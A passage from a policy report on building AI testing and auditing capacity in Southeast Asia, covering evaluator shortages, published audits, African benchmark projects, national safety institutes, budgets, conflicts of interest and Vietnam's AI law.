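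That list suits a team that tests frontier models, but auditing a deployed system takes a different mix of skills. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe how their organisation, Eticas, examined a model that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. The model scored 3.9 million children on 280 variables. Its headline score was 0.94, on a scale where 1 would mean that it ranked every child who later entered a family-separation programme above every child who did not. About 3 children in 1,000 were separated from their families. The system suggested alerts for the highest-scoring 5 per cent of children, and at that threshold it missed about one in four of those who were later separated. By the same figures, about 48 of every 50 children it flagged would have stayed with their families.

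A statistician could do part of the audit, but objecting to what the model predicted took knowledge of child welfare. The developers had tried five measures of risk and kept the one that was easiest to predict, although many mistreated children never reach the agency. The auditors also needed a confidentiality agreement to see the records, and they had to study the data closely enough to notice that the system scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the developers had left out of its training.

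Figures on how many trained evaluators Southeast Asia has are indirect. *Infrastructure First* (2026), a paper that argues for automating laboratories, uses World Bank data to report a median of 5,709 researchers per million people in the advanced economies it sampled and 420 in the countries of the Global South. At 420 per million, a country of 100 million people would have 42,000 researchers in all fields, and one of 8 million would have about 3,400. The larger country should be able to assemble a team of ten evaluators, but the smaller one may have very few people with the right background.

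*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes reported shortages of skilled staff in Malaysia and the Philippines, and a plan in Singapore to triple the number of AI practitioners. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country that *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists among Asia's main sources of AI talent and research.

A public testing body would also have to compete for staff. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) places digital platforms, regional banks and telecoms companies at the centre of Southeast Asia's AI job market. New AI staff go disproportionately to firms that have already hired many. Between 2010 and 2022, a firm's rate of AI hiring rose with its past AI hires to the power of 1.24, so a firm with ten times as many past hires as a rival would attract new ones about 17 times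 as fast. The equivalent figure is about 11 times for AI jobs in the United States and Europe, and about nine times for other jobs in Southeast Asia.

A new institute has no past hires to help attract applicants, and a civil service salary may not make up for that. These figures don't cover how many people already test AI systems, how much less a ministry would pay them, or how many have emigrated. A government planning a testing body would have to get that information from its own universities and employers.

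Training programmes can increase the supply of evaluators, but many teach the easier skills. India has awarded 686 AI fellowships across 178 institutions and approved 543 data and AI labs in vocational colleges, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. The labs teach subjects such as data annotation and curation, which prepare people to label a model's answers but not to design tests.

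### Money or skill

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in the ten years to July 2026, or ten to fifteen by the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit in Southeast Asia. The closest was an assessment of AI tools for coastal communities in Indonesia, one of thirteen lighter assessments that Eticas carried out with GIZ, the German development agency. In Britain, a government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance (audits, testing tools and related services) in 2024.

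This compares a count of firms with a count of published reports, so the two figures are not equivalent. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance, and the paper does not count the audits that British firms have published. The count for the Global South may also be too low, because the paper describes no systematic search and many audits stay private. Eticas completed three full audits in Latin America, but only one became public. Banks in Bangkok or Jakarta may have paid for audits that outsiders don't know about. Regional test sets such as SEA-SafeguardBench do not count as audits, because they test models rather than systems in use. Still, a private audit does not help the people whom a system scores or give other governments anything to learn from.

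Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the underlying problem is a lack of money and demand. In their view, auditors appear wherever someone requires audits and pays for them, and nobody with power over AI systems deployed in the Global South has to do either. They point out that American securities laws created the modern financial audit industry in the 1930s. The Equator Principles, which banks adopted in 2003, required borrowers to assess environmental and social harm, which led to a profession of assessors in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding AI projects.

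Eticas used 2,874 records from one hospital and a publicly available toolkit to audit Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Among flagged patients aged 18 to 39, the prediction was correct for 67.9 per cent of the men but only 39.3 per cent of the women. A university statistics department in Manila could probably do the same analysis if a hospital gave it the records.

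India's experience also suggests that there are more willing applicants than grants. Its Safe and Trusted AI programme received more than 2,000 proposals in its first round and chose eight, NDTV reports. In the second round it received more than 400 and chose five, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025). *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the programme's five-year budget as 20.46 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), out of 10,371.92 crore for the whole IndiaAI Mission. The programme's share is roughly $2.5 million, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Many of the proposals may have been poor, but it would be surprising if only 13 out of more than 2,400 were worth funding.

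Parts of the same paper undermine its thesis. Galdon Clavell and Magaard explain that Eticas can work cheaply because it learned where to look from several hundred earlier audits and assessments. A new team in Hanoi would lack that experience, and a grant would not provide it immediately. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also describe weak state institutions as the hardest constraint they encounter, because many lack the staff or authority to act on a system's output.

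Demand does not guarantee audits either. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to commission annual bias audits, but fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered published one. A survey of the field found that only 37 per cent of self-described audit practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

A larger budget can also go unspent. India's government budgeted 2,000 crore rupees for the IndiaAI Mission in 2025–26 and later cut its estimate to 800 crore, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). It budgeted 1,000 crore for the following year, and Jindal Global University's *Union Budget 2026-27* links that amount to the ministry's limited ability to spend the money. The mission spends most of its money on computing, models and startups, so this is only indirect evidence about funding for auditors.

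Eticas also has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The paper discloses both facts and argues that the regions where systems operate should build and keep the capacity to evaluate them. But if a development bank required audits now, experienced foreign firms would be best placed to win the contracts.

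The thesis is most convincing for audits like that of Robot Laura, because several Southeast Asian countries already have the statisticians and doctors for such work and mainly need someone to commission it. It is less convincing for agentic tests and attacks on frontier models, in which few people anywhere have much practice. Extra money for that work would at first mostly raise the pay of the people who can already do it.

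### Twelve projects in Africa

Universities and research communities already employ many of the people a testing team would need, so a government could fund a network of these groups before it builds an institute. Adan and colleagues studied African projects that show how such arrangements can work. They searched more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers rated each project from public documents and settled disagreements by discussion.

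African teams led six projects that tested models. Three of these (AfroBench, IrokoBench and Uhura) came from Masakhane, a research community that works on African languages.

| Project | What the team tested | Resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | About 20 chip-hours, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant | High, limited by cost |
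| SAfriSenti | Recognition of sentiment, using over 115,000 tweets in five languages | University computers, paid cloud services and volunteer annotators | High, limited by volunteers |
| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model, on six tasks | Eight A100 chips on Microsoft credits | Partial |
| AfroBench | Models in 64 languages, on 15 tasks | Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Models in 17 languages, on three tasks | Five short-term sources of grants and credits | Partial |
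| Uhura | Science knowledge and truthfulness in six languages | Free OpenAI credits | Partial |

Two of the other projects were joint tests that included Kenya's institute. In another two, researchers abroad designed and analyzed the studies, using African medical data or knowledge. The last two reviewed existing evidence without running any models.

Computing was a small part of the work. Sunbird's 20 chip-hours would cost about $50 at the rental price of $2.50 an hour. Preparing 270 hours of training audio and 6,910 test samples must have taken far more effort. SAfriSenti had no outside funding, and its reliance on volunteers limited how much it could label.

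A study of fetal ultrasound also needed very little hardware. Researchers in Barcelona ran it on one ordinary graphics card, using scans from 120 patients in five African countries. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit only for collecting images. Adan and colleagues conclude that the barrier was a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority, which is evidence that more than money is missing. However, hospitals are an unlikely place to find AI evaluators, and the documents do not show whether anyone invited African computer scientists to take part.

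Teams in these projects that had only design authority never achieved more than partial independence, partly because of the study's definitions. Sunbird and Lelapa show how much those definitions matter. Both designed their own studies, ran them and published the results. Sunbird, which had a grant, was rated high for independence, while Lelapa, which had credits that Microsoft could withdraw, was rated partial. The study shows that these teams were vulnerable to pressure, but it documents no case of a provider cutting off a team or suppressing a result.

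None of the programmes that supported these projects renews automatically. Amazon's research credits run in 12-month cycles, and the commercial programmes do not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench depended on five sources of support, each with its own application. A team in Jakarta that wanted to repeat its election test on every major new model could spend much of its time applying for credits.

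AfroBench's team made the benchmark cheaper for others to run by releasing a smaller version. But none of the twelve projects documents a permanent team with its own computing resources and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own.

### India's institute and Southeast Asia's research groups

India has tried to build an official testing body out of universities and other existing organisations. The National e-Governance Division (2025) announced that the IndiaAI Safety Institute would have a central hub and a network of partners. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, each partner sets up a dedicated cell and the institute divides the work among the cells. Universities, research bodies, companies and startups that already had the expertise and infrastructure could apply until July 2025.

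This design avoids the cost of a large new laboratory and gives academics an official role. A university in Chennai, for example, could test systems in Tamil while another institution tested medical software. The hub assigns the work after considering the partners' expertise and the subjects they proposed, but a cell could still end up running tests that others designed. The institute also belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, which supports 20 Indian foundation models, as *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports. A cell that finds a serious fault in one of those models would have to report it to the programme that paid for the model.

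The mission has also approved about 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, an average of 39,000 each. Even one such allocation would cover a great many tests of finished models. India's testers seem more likely to run short of staff, money for salaries, or authority than computing power.

There is little public evidence of what the institute has achieved. More than a year and a half after the announcement, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). A headline is poor evidence of what the cells have done, but it suggests that not everyone sees the network as a working institute.

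AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, launched an evaluation platform with Josh Talks AI in August 2026. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) describes tests of voice systems and language models that cover Indian accents, dialects, safety and legal reasoning.

Southeast Asia has several groups that could form a similar network. One is SEACrowd, a research community that works on the region's languages. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026), a paper by SEACrowd members, adapts a test of customer-service agents to Filipino, Indonesian, Mandarin, Thai and Vietnamese. It varies the language of the conversation, the tool descriptions and the setting of the tasks, which helps testers see where an agent begins to fail.

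The team's seven members also list affiliations with AI Singapore, Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, the University of Indonesia, VISTEC, Cohere (a Canadian AI developer), and a Thai banking group's data company. Such a network can involve people whom a public institute could not afford to hire full-time. It also needs a conflict-of-interest rule so that nobody helps test their own employer's model.

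AI Singapore is a national programme with more stable backing, but it serves Singapore's priorities. A Cambodian university could learn a lot from working with AI Singapore but would have no guarantee of continued access to its computers.

AI Safety Asia has concentrated on policy. Its co-founder and one of its analysts helped write the report by Chua and colleagues, and the organisation held six roundtables for that report with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. Technical researchers could use those contacts to find out which tests a ministry needs and to get someone there to read the results.

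Brookings' *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* proposes that richer countries share computing credits and exchange staff with the region. Exchanges would help with the skills that are hardest to learn from papers, such as running agentic tests. Credits would also help, but they would leave Southeast Asian teams in AfroBench's position unless the agreement lasted for years and protected the teams' right to publish.

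### What universities can and cannot supply

University networks are good at designing tests because they bring together native speakers, statisticians and subject experts, who have professional reasons to publish. They can also examine some systems without anyone's permission. For example, a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed an Argentine system for predicting teenage pregnancy from its published method. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the researchers found contaminated training data and bias.

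Confidential access is harder to get. Amnesty International tried to audit an Indian state's system for matching welfare records but could not get access, so it published its methodology and human rights findings instead. The auditors of the child-welfare model got access because the institution that had funded the system wanted it inspected. But the organisations that commissioned the audit never released the report, and Eticas can describe the findings only without naming the country. A university may therefore have to accept strict confidentiality to see the records, even though this may prevent it from warning the public.

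GobLab, a centre at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, has assessed more than a dozen government systems since 2021 in collaboration with the agencies involved. As a workable compromise, it publishes case summaries instead of full audit reports. A university in Kuala Lumpur could propose a similar arrangement to a ministry. They should agree in the contract on what the university may publish before anyone knows the results, because an agency will be less willing to allow publication after seeing unfavourable findings.

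Networks also struggle to keep testing over time, since students graduate and grants end. A small permanent team would help by keeping the question sets, logs and agreements in order, and students and specialists could join it for particular tests. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, five evaluators working 2,000 hours a year would cost $200,000, about two fifths of the average annual budget of India's Safe and Trusted AI programme. The team would cost more if it had to match the pay of banks and digital platforms.

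A university's findings carry no official weight by themselves. In Buenos Aires, two civil society organisations challenged the city's facial recognition system in court. Court-ordered technical examinations showed that the authorities had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, and in 2022 the court declared the system unconstitutional. Academics could supply the expertise for a similar case in Manila or Jakarta, but they would need a court, regulator or ministry with the authority to obtain the records and act on the findings.

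## National testing bodies in Southeast Asia

A public body can obtain records, pay for repeated tests and take official responsibility for the results. Singapore has had a national AI testing institute since 2024. Malaysia launched one in July 2026 and is still building it. Thailand has given risk testing to a centre that also trains people and writes guidance. In Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines, the job falls to ministries and research agencies with many other duties.

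Governments often announce an institute well before it can test anything, so its launch date is not a reliable measure of capacity. An announced body has a name and a remit, while an operating body also has staff who run tests. A publishing body has released results for at least one model built abroad, which lets outsiders judge the quality of its work.

| Country | Lead body | Legal form | Budget | Technical staff and computing | Stage as a tester |
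|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, since 2024 | University centre working with a statutory board | S$50 million for the host centre, from October 2022 | Not stated | Publishing |
| Malaysia | Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe), since July 2026 | Part of a government company | Nearly RM20 million in 2026 for the company's predecessor | Not stated | Announced |
| Thailand | AI Governance Practice Center, since 2025 | Part of a public agency | Not stated | Not stated | Announced; already active in training and guidance |
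| Indonesia | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Ministry | No separate sum for testing known | Not stated | No dedicated tester known |
| Vietnam | Ministry of Science and Technology | Ministry | No separate sum for testing known | Not stated | No dedicated tester known |
| Philippines | Shared among three departments | Government departments | No separate sum for testing known | Not stated | No dedicated tester known |

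"Not stated" means that the official descriptions and press reports discussed below do not give the figure, though the governments may well have it. A neighbouring country deciding whether to rely on one of these bodies would need to ask how many people there can run a test.

### Singapore's AI Safety Institute

In 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, the country's AI safety institute. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre leads the technical work in partnership with IMDA, the responsible agency, which also develops baseline policy and represents the institute abroad. The institute gets its researchers from the university and its official standing from IMDA, since a university lacks such standing.

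The National Research Foundation and IMDA fund the centre with a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022, before the AI Safety Institute existed. The grant also covers work with companies on commercial products, a place for businesses to test ways of sharing data, and the training of 100 researchers in digital trust. The institute's share must therefore be less than S$50 million, though IMDA may fund some of the institute's work separately.

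The Digital Trust Centre listed four initial areas of interest for the institute: testing, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance, and policy. The institute's published work now focuses heavily on testing agents and testing across languages. It has worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety benchmarks, with Canada's to check whether automated judges score consistently across languages, and with South Korea's to study how agents leak data during routine tasks. These are sensible choices for a small institute because they draw on skills that Singapore has in abundance and don't require secret knowledge of weapons or access to a developer's internal systems.

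The institute also studies AI's effects on users, including emotional dependency and "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking. It is working with South Korea's institute and the Singapore AI Safety Hub on AgentID, a tool for identifying and managing AI agents.

Singapore clearly meets the criterion of publishing results on foreign models. After its first red teaming challenge, IMDA reported cultural stereotypes in American models, including one from Anthropic. Anthropic still signed its memorandum with Singapore in October 2026. This is modest evidence that a government in the region can publish criticism of a developer and still work with it. But stereotypes are a fairly mild embarrassment, and a finding that a model helped with a serious crime might strain relations more.

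Lee considers IMDA's June agreement with Microsoft in light of the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown software flaws and build attacks on them without human direction. The agreement includes joint research on agents but no firm promise of access to unreleased models. Even in Singapore, published testing covers languages and everyday harms much better than models' most dangerous abilities.

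Singapore helps its neighbours mainly through workshops and red teaming challenges. The January 2026 challenge gave some people in Vientiane and Phnom Penh practical experience of attacking an AI application. But such events leave behind no permanent staff or computing power, and participants return to their usual jobs. The neighbours also cannot count on receiving what Singapore learns from developers. TechNode Global reports that findings under the Microsoft agreement may go to "relevant ecosystem partners where appropriate", which does not entitle a Cambodian ministry to see them.

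### Malaysia's institute

Malaysia launched its National AI Office in December 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Majid, was a "one-man band" that year with seven tasks to deliver, according to Whyte, who interviewed him for the New Zealand news site Interest.co.nz. On 28 July 2026 the office became AI Malaysia Berhad, which GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute to steer national AI* describes as a permanent corporation under the Ministry of Digital.

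AI Malaysia's *FAQ* says that becoming a company gives it a broader mandate, more room to act and a better chance of attracting specialists. A company can usually set salaries more freely than a ministry, which would help it compete with banks and digital platforms for staff. But company status does not give AI Malaysia the right to enter a hospital or demand a developer's records. A mandate that rests on a government decision is also easier to change than one written into a statute.

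MY-AISafe is one of AI Malaysia's six functions. The others are strategy, governance, international partnerships, developing skills, and carrying out the National AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2030. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026), the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the institute would research, test and assess AI safety risks, and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for every sector that needs them. GovInsider adds that the institute would help regulators and organisations judge the risks of the AI they adopt.

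The name can be misleading. *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025), from the think tank ISIS Malaysia, associates such institutes with the most advanced models. MY-AISafe is closer to an in-house government adviser on deployed systems. It would, for example, help the health ministry check a diagnostic tool. This role probably suits it better, because Malaysian law can apply to deployed systems.

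MY-AISafe does not yet appear to be testing AI systems. On 24 November, almost four months after the launch, Gobind told parliament that the government was still developing it. The milestones in AI Malaysia's *About NAIO* end with the July launch and include no tests. Neither AI Malaysia's account of its role nor GovInsider's report on the launch gives the institute's budget or number of staff. Four months is little time to hire specialists, so the lack of results is no sign of failure, but other governments should not yet rely on Malaysia to test models for them.

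Demand for AI testing may arrive before testing bodies have the staff to meet it. Malaysia's government expects to table an AI bill early in 2027 that would bring stricter safety controls and testing for high-risk systems, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). Hospitals and banks will need guidance on what counts as an adequate test.

Gobind's statement to parliament also suggests a good first project. He said the government wants to monitor the risk that AI companions and chatbots could make children emotionally dependent. MY-AISafe could simulate long conversations between such a chatbot and a lonely 13-year-old, in Malay, Tamil, Mandarin and English. Reviewers who work with children could then score whether the chatbot encourages the child to talk to a parent or friend, or to stay online. The test would need only an ordinary account with each service, as long as the terms allowed it.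 The Singapore institute already studies emotional dependency. The simulations would not show how many real children become dependent, so the health ministry would also need to collect evidence from clinics and schools.

### Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines

Thailand's AI Governance Practice Center grew out of a governance centre at the Electronic Transactions Development Agency, a public body that promotes online services and supervises digital platforms. It now covers capacity building, risk testing and "playbooks", or practical guides to governing AI. This description comes from an interview with Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group. BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry, republished the interview.

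A hospital in Chiang Mai can follow a playbook by checking an AI system before using it and naming a person responsible for it, but it needs a test to find out whether the system misreads Thai medical notes. A centre that only writes playbooks could therefore be useful for years without measuring anything. The most detailed published safety results in Thai come from research papers such as *ThaiSafetyBench*, and the LANTA supercomputer belongs to the national science agency, under a different ministry. Since Thailand already has test questions, researchers and chips, the centre might contribute most by bringing them together and turning the results into advice that ministries follow.

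Indonesia has the strongest case for its own tester, because it has by far the largest population in the region and a market that developers would not want to lose. Its Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs leads on AI policy, but much of the technical expertise is at universities and at BRIN, the national research agency. KORIKA, which brings together researchers and industry, also has a role. Chua and colleagues list its president, Hammam Riza, among their contributors and note that he was an Indonesian delegate to Britain's AI summit. The ministry knows which harms are politically urgent, but would need BRIN or a university to measure them. A standing agreement with a small team at one of these would be quicker than founding an institute, and the team could begin with the election prompts.

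In Vietnam, the Ministry of Science and Technology absorbed the information and communications ministry in 2025, which put research, telecoms and AI policy under one minister. This makes it easier to say who should set up a testing team. Computing power and data are more complicated, because the Ministry of Public Security runs the new national data centre. A testing team that used the centre would gain secure computing in Vietnam. But a police ministry would then hold what Adan and colleagues call infrastructure authority, and researchers might hesitate to publish some findings, for example about an AI system used in policing.

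Three departments share responsibility for AI in the Philippines. The Department of Trade and Industry drew up the national AI strategy and launched a centre for AI research in 2024, the Department of Science and Technology funds and does research, and the Department of Information and Communications Technology runs digital government. The science department's Advanced Science and Technology Institute, where a contributor to the report by Chua and colleagues worked, would be a good place for a testing team because it already has engineers and runs computers for researchers. It would be harder to get the other two departments to send the institute their systems and respond to its findings.

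Joining NAAIMES would give officials from Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines regular contact with people who test AI systems, though membership alone would not give these countries the ability to test. All three sent testers to Singapore's challenge in January 2026, so each has at least a few testers to start with.

### The five smaller states

Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste have even fewer specialists to draw on, and most of their governments are still writing basic rules for digital services. The list of contributors to the report by Chua and colleagues gives a rough idea of who deals with AI there. It includes the policy director of Cambodia's Digital Government Committee, a research head at a Bruneian cybersecurity company, and a director of information systems from Timor-Leste. The contributor based in Laos worked for the United Nations Development Programme. The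 only serving government official on the list with AI safety in their job title came from Singapore. The contributors did not formally represent their countries, and the report describes the situation in mid-2025.

Such countries sometimes start with a self-assessment. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology helps a government judge how prepared it is to develop and govern AI, but it does not measure how any model behaves in Khmer or Tetum.

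A full institute would make little sense in Timor-Leste. One or two officials who can read a system card, write a testing requirement into a contract and commission a university or a foreign institute would be far more useful. They could also keep a private set of local test questions for others to run. Brunei is rich enough to pay for such work, but Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste would probably need outside money. In Myanmar, where the military holds power, a body that tests AI for the state may end up helping it to watch and censor people. Outside funders there might do better to support independent researchers working in Burmese and the country's minority languages.

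### How far the money would go

Britain's AISI is the usual benchmark for a national testing body. The government gave its forerunner an initial £100 million in 2023, and in 2025 the institute advertised £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Malaysia's National AI Office received RM10 million in 2025 (Werner, *Malaysia Establishes National AI Office to Drive Regional Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024, in a later update). Its 2026 allocation was nearly RM20 million (Bernama, *RM5.9 Billion Cross-Ministry Allocation to Keep Malaysia at Forefront of AI Development*, 2025), which TechNode Global converted to $4.73 million.

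| Body | Published sum | What it pays for | Rough yearly value in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | £66 million a year (2025) | The whole institute | $88 million |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million from October 2022 | All the centre's research, training and work with companies | $8 million, if spread over five years |
| Malaysia's National AI Office | Nearly RM20 million (2026) | Skills, digital infrastructure and the AI industry | $4.7 million |
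| India's Safe and Trusted AI programme | 20.46 crore rupees over five years | Mostly research projects | $0.5 million |

Britain's institute therefore had more than 18 times as much money as the whole Malaysian office, which had no testing institute at the time. This comparison understates the gap in funding for testing, because the British sum pays for testing and safety research while the Malaysian one had to cover skills, infrastructure and industry. The British figure also leaves out some of the institute's other state support, such as time on public supercomputers and advice from the intelligence agencies.

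A useful Malaysian team would cost far less than this. Ten evaluators working 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour would cost $400,000. Renting eight H100 chips all year would add about $175,000. Running 100 agentic tasks three times each, in five languages, on six new models a year would add about $240,000 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. The total of roughly $815,000 is about a sixth of the National AI Office's 2026 allocation. It would be about a quarter if the evaluators earned twice as much. These figures exclude offices, translators and outside reviewers.

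The team could test each major model for local harms and audit a few public systems every year. Unlike Britain's institute, it would have no specialists in biological weapons and could not spend thousands of hours attacking one developer's safeguards. Developers would also have less reason to show it an unreleased model. A larger budget would narrow some of these gaps, but the team could hire specialists only if there were qualified people who wanted the job.

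Malaysia is short of such people. In The Star's *Four years for AI excellence* (2026), Majid estimated that the country has about 3,000 AI professionals and needs 30,000. The second figure depends on how much AI the country hopes to build and use, and Majid, as head of an AI office, has an interest in a high estimate. If the first figure is right, a team of ten would take about one in 300 of the country's AI professionals, and only some of the 3,000 would know how to design a test. Hiring may well be the main limit on MY-AISafe in its first years.

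How much money the institute gets will depend on decisions inside AI Malaysia. In August, Gobind said AI Malaysia needed "significant funding support" in the 2027 budget to bring in experts and build infrastructure. Bernama's *Digital Ministry Studying Incentives To Promote AI Use In 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that he also wanted the budget to widen the use of AI and was worried about its cost for small traders. Testing will have to compete with these aims for the same money. Its benefits will be less visible than the immediate benefit of cheap AI tools to traders, because few voters will notice a dangerous failure that testers caught in time.

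### A tester inside an agency that promotes AI

AI Malaysia's main job is to increase the use of AI. MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026) calls it the "core execution entity" for speeding up adoption in government, business and society, and presents the safety institute as a way to build public trust in AI. The same company will therefore promote AI systems and test some of them.

Malaysia has so few specialists that it has a good practical reason to keep them together. A separate institute would need its own director, lawyers, accountants and computers before it could run any tests, and it would compete with AI Malaysia for the same engineers. In one organisation, an engineer who helps one ministry install a chatbot can later help test another ministry's system.

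Being close to the promoters also gives testers information. AI Malaysia coordinates AI projects across ministries, so its testers could learn about a new system while its designers can still change it. An outside institute might hear of it only after launch and then have to negotiate for access. AI Malaysia could request access from within government, much as the funder of the Latin American child-welfare model did for its auditors.

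A body that promotes AI can also have an honest interest in safety. AI Malaysia says it wants the country to be known for trusted governance rather than compete only on frontier research. A scandal over a faulty public system would damage that plan, so a far-sighted chief executive would want to find faults before they caused one.

Problems arise when a test finding conflicts with an adoption target. Suppose AI Malaysia has spent a year persuading public clinics to adopt a chatbot, and MY-AISafe finds that it gives dangerous advice in Tamil. The managers who decide whether to publish would be the ones who promised the minister that every clinic would have it by December. They could avoid publishing without openly suppressing the finding, by asking for another round of tests, sharing the result only with the supplier, or moving the staff to another project. Each step would look reasonable,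 but patients would keep using the chatbot.

The mission to build trust adds to this pressure. A good test should lower trust in a system that does not deserve it. If AI Malaysia judges the institute by whether Malaysians feel more confident about AI, the institute's testers will learn to prefer subjects likely to produce favourable results.

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the classic case of this conflict of interest. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave safety to a separate regulator after years of complaints that promotion came first. MY-AISafe differs because it has no announced power to license or ban anything, so a conflict of interest cannot lead it to give a dangerous system legal approval. But a body without such powers has influence only through its findings, and it loses most of that influence if its managers withhold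 them.

Nearly every government that has built an AI safety institute has put it close to the people who promote AI, probably because they had the expertise and money. Britain's AISI belongs to the science and technology department, which also wants British companies and public services to use more AI. In Singapore, IMDA's task is to develop the digital economy, and the Digital Trust Centre exists partly to help industry digitalise and to strengthen the country's reputation as a trusted hub. AISI and the Digital Trust Centre still publish unwelcome results about foreign models.

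Those examples provide more evidence about foreign models than about domestic ones. IMDA loses little when it reports that an American model repeats a stereotype about Indonesians. Its 2026 challenge included a version of Singapore's SEA-LION model, but nobody was deciding whether to keep that model in service. A published report that found a system unsafe after the government had bought and promoted it would be stronger evidence of independence.

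Malaysia could therefore treat the two kinds of work differently. MY-AISafe is well placed to test foreign models in Malay and Tamil, where AI Malaysia's interests and the public's mostly agree, unless the developer is also planning a large investment in the country. For systems that AI Malaysia has promoted, a university or an outside auditor should run or at least repeat the test, and report to someone outside the company. The Auditor-General, whose reports on public spending go to parliament, would be one candidate.

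Some protections would cost very little even if the institute stays where it is. The government could give it its own budget line, so that managers cannot move its money to an adoption campaign mid-year. It could also appoint the institute's head for a fixed term and let that person decide what to publish. Testers could register their questions and pass marks before each run and publish the results within a set period, such as 90 days, with an exception for security flaws that the developer has not yet fixed. The supplier and AI Malaysia could comment on the findings but not change them.

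Rules of this kind matter more than whether the institute is a separate body. A separate body whose director the minister can dismiss at will could be just as timid, and in a country with few specialists it could also lack staff. With ten good evaluators and a right to publish, MY-AISafe could do honest work inside AI Malaysia. It would still need access to companies' and ministries' systems, which they could refuse.

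## Legal power to demand tests and act on the results

A company or ministry can refuse testing unless a law or contract requires it to cooperate. Vietnam was the first country in Southeast Asia to pass an AI law, so it is the best place to see how much such a law helps.

### A dangerous answer in Vietnamese

Suppose Vietnam's health ministry puts 300 questions about medicines to an American company's chatbot, and doctors judge 12 of the answers dangerous. One of those answers tells a parent to give a toddler an adult dose of paracetamol. The failure rate is 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 7 per cent.

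The AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the government's news portal, translates the full text. The law divides responsibility among developers, who build or train a system; providers, who put it on the market under their own name; and deployers, who use it in their work. The American company is both developer and provider of its chatbot. If a pharmacy chain in Hanoi sold its own app running on the same model, the chain would be the provider and would have most of the duties.

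The government's options run from a polite letter to a block:

| Step | What it depends on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the company to fix the problem | Convincing evidence | The company can refuse |
| Demand records | An official inspection | Protection for trade secrets |
| Reclassify the chatbot as high-risk | An error in the company's own classification | The company can reply that it did not build the chatbot for medicine |
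| Order a reassessment, suspension or recall | A serious incident | A test result may not count as one |
| Stop public bodies from buying it | A purchasing decision | Private customers can still use it |
| Fine the company | A breach of the law | The company may have no assets in Vietnam |
| Block the service | Telecoms or cybersecurity law | People who use it safely lose it too |

The health ministry should send its logs with the first letter, because a company that later contests an order will ask which version the testers used and how the doctors scored the answers. If the company does nothing, the case goes to the Ministry of Science and Technology, the lead agency for AI.

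That ministry would probably look first at the chatbot's risk level, which the provider assigns. A high-risk system could cause significant harm to life, health or legal rights, among other things, while a medium-risk one could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. A company would probably call a general chatbot medium-risk. The 12 answers are evidence that it is high-risk, but the same reasoning would make almost every general chatbot high-risk.

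A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements, before it goes into service. The prime minister decides which high-risk systems need a certificate from a registered or recognised outside body. Providers may assess the rest themselves. The requirements are mostly procedural, such as managing risks, keeping records and allowing human oversight. None sets a maximum rate of dangerous answers in Vietnamese, so the chatbot could pass. However, the assessment must also follow any technical standards that exist, and the government could put such a limit in a standard.

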